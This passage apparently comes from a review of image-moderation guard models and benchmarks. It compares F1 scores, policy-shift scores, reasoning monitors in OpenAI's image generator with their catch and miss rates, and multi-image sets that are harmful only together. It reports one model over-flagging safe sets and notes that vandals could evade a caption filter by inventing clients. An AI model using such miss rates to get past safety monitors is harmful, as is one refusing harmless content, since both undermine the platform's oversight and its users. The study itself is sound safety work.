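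A version trained with only the second stage, RL, can be compared more fairly with QwenGuard, which was fine-tuned on the same data. The RL version scored 0.624 on UnsafeBench, and QwenGuard scored 0.436. Fine-tuning had also made QwenGuard worse at following instructions. When asked a multiple-choice question about cars on a street, it replied with a safety assessment.

But the RL version scored 0.456 overall on SafeEditBench, lower than the untrained model's 0.487. Training on edited pairs raised the score to 0.494, just 0.007 above the untrained model.

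### Verdicts that should flip

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of the same ability in *PolicyShiftGuard*. It combines 265 images with 28 policies to make 2,000 cases, and 262 of the images are safe under some policies and unsafe under others. For example, a policy for medical education allows nudity that a family policy blocks. They report F1 and a policy shift score out of 100, which gives credit only when a model correctly changes its verdict on the same image when the policy changes.

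| Model | F1 | Policy shift score | Seconds per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.196 | 1.6 | 0.28 |
| SafeGuard-VL (RL only) | 0.510 | 4.0 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.398 | 18.8 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.578 | 45.5 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.706 | 50.6 | 5.96 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 0.769 | 72.1 | 0.16 |

People reached an F1 of 0.901. SafeGuard-VL's F1 isn't far below GPT-5.4's, but it almost never changed its verdict correctly.

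PolicyShiftGuard, Song and colleagues' own model, learned from pairs of cases with the same image, one with a policy that blocks it and one with a policy that allows it. If s is the model's score for "unsafe" and m a chosen margin, part of the training minimises:

loss = max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(allowing policy)])

With m = 1 and scores of 2.0 and 1.5, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero only when the blocking policy's score is at least 1 higher than the other policy's. Since the image is the same in both cases, the model can lower this loss only by using the policy.

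PolicyShiftGuard's skill carried over only partly to new policies. Its F1 was 0.868 on policies like those it was trained on and 0.670 on policies held out from training, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.742.

The labels in this test come from a procedure much like GUARDEN's. Three vision-language models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon, and code then applied the policy to the majority answers. This keeps the labels consistent, but a forged banknote that all three models mistook for a real one would get the wrong label under every policy that bans forgeries.

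### Workplace hazards as written rules

Ng and colleagues apply each rule to many different scenes, whereas the tests above change the policy or one detail of the picture. Their CompliVision dataset has 54 rules from workplace and road regulations, in 15 groups such as ladder use and pedestrian crossings. They paired each image with the five groups for its setting, which gives 15,030 image–rule pairs. The scene violates the rules in 2,393 pairs and complies in 3,567, and the rules don't apply in the other 9,070.

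The main model was LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three answers) rose from 0.21 with a minimal prompt to 0.57 with a prompt that fixed the answer format, told the model to check whether the rule applied, and asked it to think before answering. Both prompts were tested with the same images and rules, so the difference can't come from what the images showed.

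Training on labelled examples helped even more. The last column shows active learning, in which people labelled only those pairs where two prompts gave different answers or the model had low confidence. The model's own answers served as labels for the rest. The scores are macro F1:

| Setting | No training | About 4,000 human labels | Active learning (human labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 (1,054) |
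| Construction | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.84 (1,362) |
| Warehouse | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.87 (1,246) |

Before training, LLaVA gave the right answer for 40% of the construction pairs, whereas answering "not applicable" every time would have been right for about 67%. So a written rule without examples was far from enough for this fairly old and small model.

The training and test images came from the same searches of stock-photo sites and were judged by the same rules, so the results don't show whether training on some rules helps a model apply a new one.

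### Does it help to write out the reasoning?

Many newer guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes time. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared one of them, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, with a fast model called ResponseGuard. Both were trained on the same set of about 123,000 examples, but the written reasoning was left out of ResponseGuard's training.

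ResponseGuard is a similarity filter. It turns a user's request, a chatbot's reply and any image into one embedding, then uses cosine similarity to compare that embedding with two "safe" and four "harmful" reference vectors learned in training. It takes no written policy, so a new rule would require new training.

These are the F1 scores on the tests with images:

| Test | With reasoning | Label only |
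|---|---|---|
| Harmful images | 0.709 | 0.655 |
| Requests with images | 0.865 | 0.824 |
| Replies with images | 0.712 | 0.716 |

The reasoning guard took 10.1 seconds per verdict, about 150 times as long as ResponseGuard, which took 0.068 seconds. An image adds 0.088 seconds, so the ratio would be closer to 65 if both guards need that extra time.

The reasoning guard was better on two of the three tests, but Na doubts that its reasoning was the cause. Regenerating the reasoning changed only 7.8% of its verdicts on images. When it gave a verdict, about 6% of its attention (the weight a model puts on each part of its input) went to the image, compared with 47% if spread evenly. Na suspects that both guards are limited by their image encoders, which stayed unchanged during training, but did not test this by retraining them. The guards also differ in size and underlying model, so the comparison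 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Song and colleagues ran the same models with and without reasoning, which isolates its effect. For Qwen3.5-35B, reasoning raised the policy shift score from 18.6 to 29.8 and the time per verdict from 0.12 to 13.1 seconds. Reasoning may therefore help more with applying an unfamiliar rule than with recognising what is in a picture. PolicyShiftGuard scored far higher with short answers, so reasoning isn't the only way to improve.

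A platform could use both kinds of guard. When Na let ResponseGuard skip the half of cases where it was least confident, its error rate on the remaining images fell from 20.1% to 8.4%. A slower model or a person could judge the cases it skipped.

### Reasoning monitors in a commercial generator

The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a reasoning model that OpenAI uses to check the prompt, any uploaded images and the finished picture against content policies. In a test with prompts designed to produce violations, this monitor caught 598 of the 685 violating images (87%) made in the generator's instant mode, and 357 of the 464 (77%) made in thinking mode, where the generator reasons before drawing. Adding a separate check on the prompts raised the totals to 96% and 87.5%.

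Thinking mode turned most of the harmful requests into harmless pictures, so the violations that remained may have been harder to spot. An automated grader counted the violations by judging each image ten times, and it may have missed some of the same ones the monitor missed.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports the results for the next version by category. In "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", the category closest to illegal activity, 2.86% of the test prompts produced an unsafe image that the safeguards didn't block. This was the highest rate of the nine categories, compared with 1.09% overall.

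The gap looks wider when measured as a share of the cases that needed blocking. For wrongdoing, the safeguards blocked 10.2% of prompts and missed 2.86%, so they stopped about 78% of these cases. The same calculation gives 95% overall and 99% for sexual content. These shares are approximate because some of the blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures. The wrongdoing sample is also small, as its percentages would fit 245 prompts with seven unsafe images getting through. OpenAI doesn't report which offences those images showed.

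### Harmless pictures that are harmful together

Sometimes no single picture breaks the rule. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three pictures, of scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. A policy might allow each of them, but together they suggest an overdose.

Lv and colleagues collected 1,434 such sets in seven categories, including regulated goods and financial crime. For most of them, a language model wrote a harmful scenario and divided its clues among several harmless scenes, which image generators then drew. The test used 287 unsafe sets and 287 safe ones:

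| System | Unsafe sets flagged | Safe sets passed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 10% | 95% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 16% | 97% |
| Baidu | 22% | 97% |
| Tencent | 30% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 67% |
| MiShield-8B | 92% | 90% |

The first four are commercial moderation services. They take one image at a time, so Lv and colleagues joined each set into a single picture for them. Joining the images accounts for part of the services' low scores. With joined pictures, GPT-5.4 found 59% of the unsafe sets instead of 76%, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 64% instead of 94%, though both still did far better than the services.

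Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 67% of the safe sets, which Lv and colleagues attribute to excessive flagging. But its precision implies that it flagged only about 47 of the other 94 safe sets, so it may have given no usable verdict on the rest.

The three large models also helped build the test. A set got an automatic label only if all three agreed on it, and people judged the rest. This probably makes the models look somewhat better than they would on sets chosen without them.

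Lv and colleagues trained their model, MiShield, on similar sets of pictures with short explanations that link objects across them. Finding such links can also produce false alarms. One safe set showed tickets or collectibles, handwritten records and an exchange of cash. MiShield correctly treated it as a hobbyist's trade, while GPT-5.4 treated it as an illicit deal. The pictures alone give little basis for choosing between these readings.

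### What more context could settle

A platform usually has more information than the picture alone, such as a caption that makes clear what an ambiguous photograph is offering. For example, "100 for 20, nobody can tell" under a picture of banknotes advertises forgeries, even if the notes in the picture are real. But a careful seller can leave the caption out or write "film props".

An account's history can help in a similar way. A police force that posts a forged note is probably warning people, while an account that posts such notes every week with a phone number is probably selling them. But new accounts have no history, and a criminal can take over an old one.

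Location can determine which law applies, for instance to a picture of cannabis plants. But the platform may know only where somebody uploaded the picture, which can be a different country from where they took it. Even if the platform knows the right country, it can't tell from that whether the grower has a licence.

Consent is the hardest to establish, because often only the people involved know about it. A wall's owner can confirm that they commissioned a mural, and a person in an intimate picture can report that they never agreed to its publication. Such a report gives the platform a fact that no model could get from the image. The absence of a report doesn't prove consent, since the person may not know the picture exists.

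The earlier example of 100 painted walls that look alike, 40 of them vandalism and the rest murals, shows how much context can add. Flagging every wall gave an F1 of 0.57. If 45 of the murals have a caption naming the client and the filter lets those through, it flags the other 55 walls, including all 40 cases of vandalism. Precision rises to 0.73 and F1 to 0.84. If half of the vandals then invent clients in their captions, the filter flags only 35 walls, of which 20 are vandalism, and F1 falls to 0.53, slightly worse than flagging every wall.
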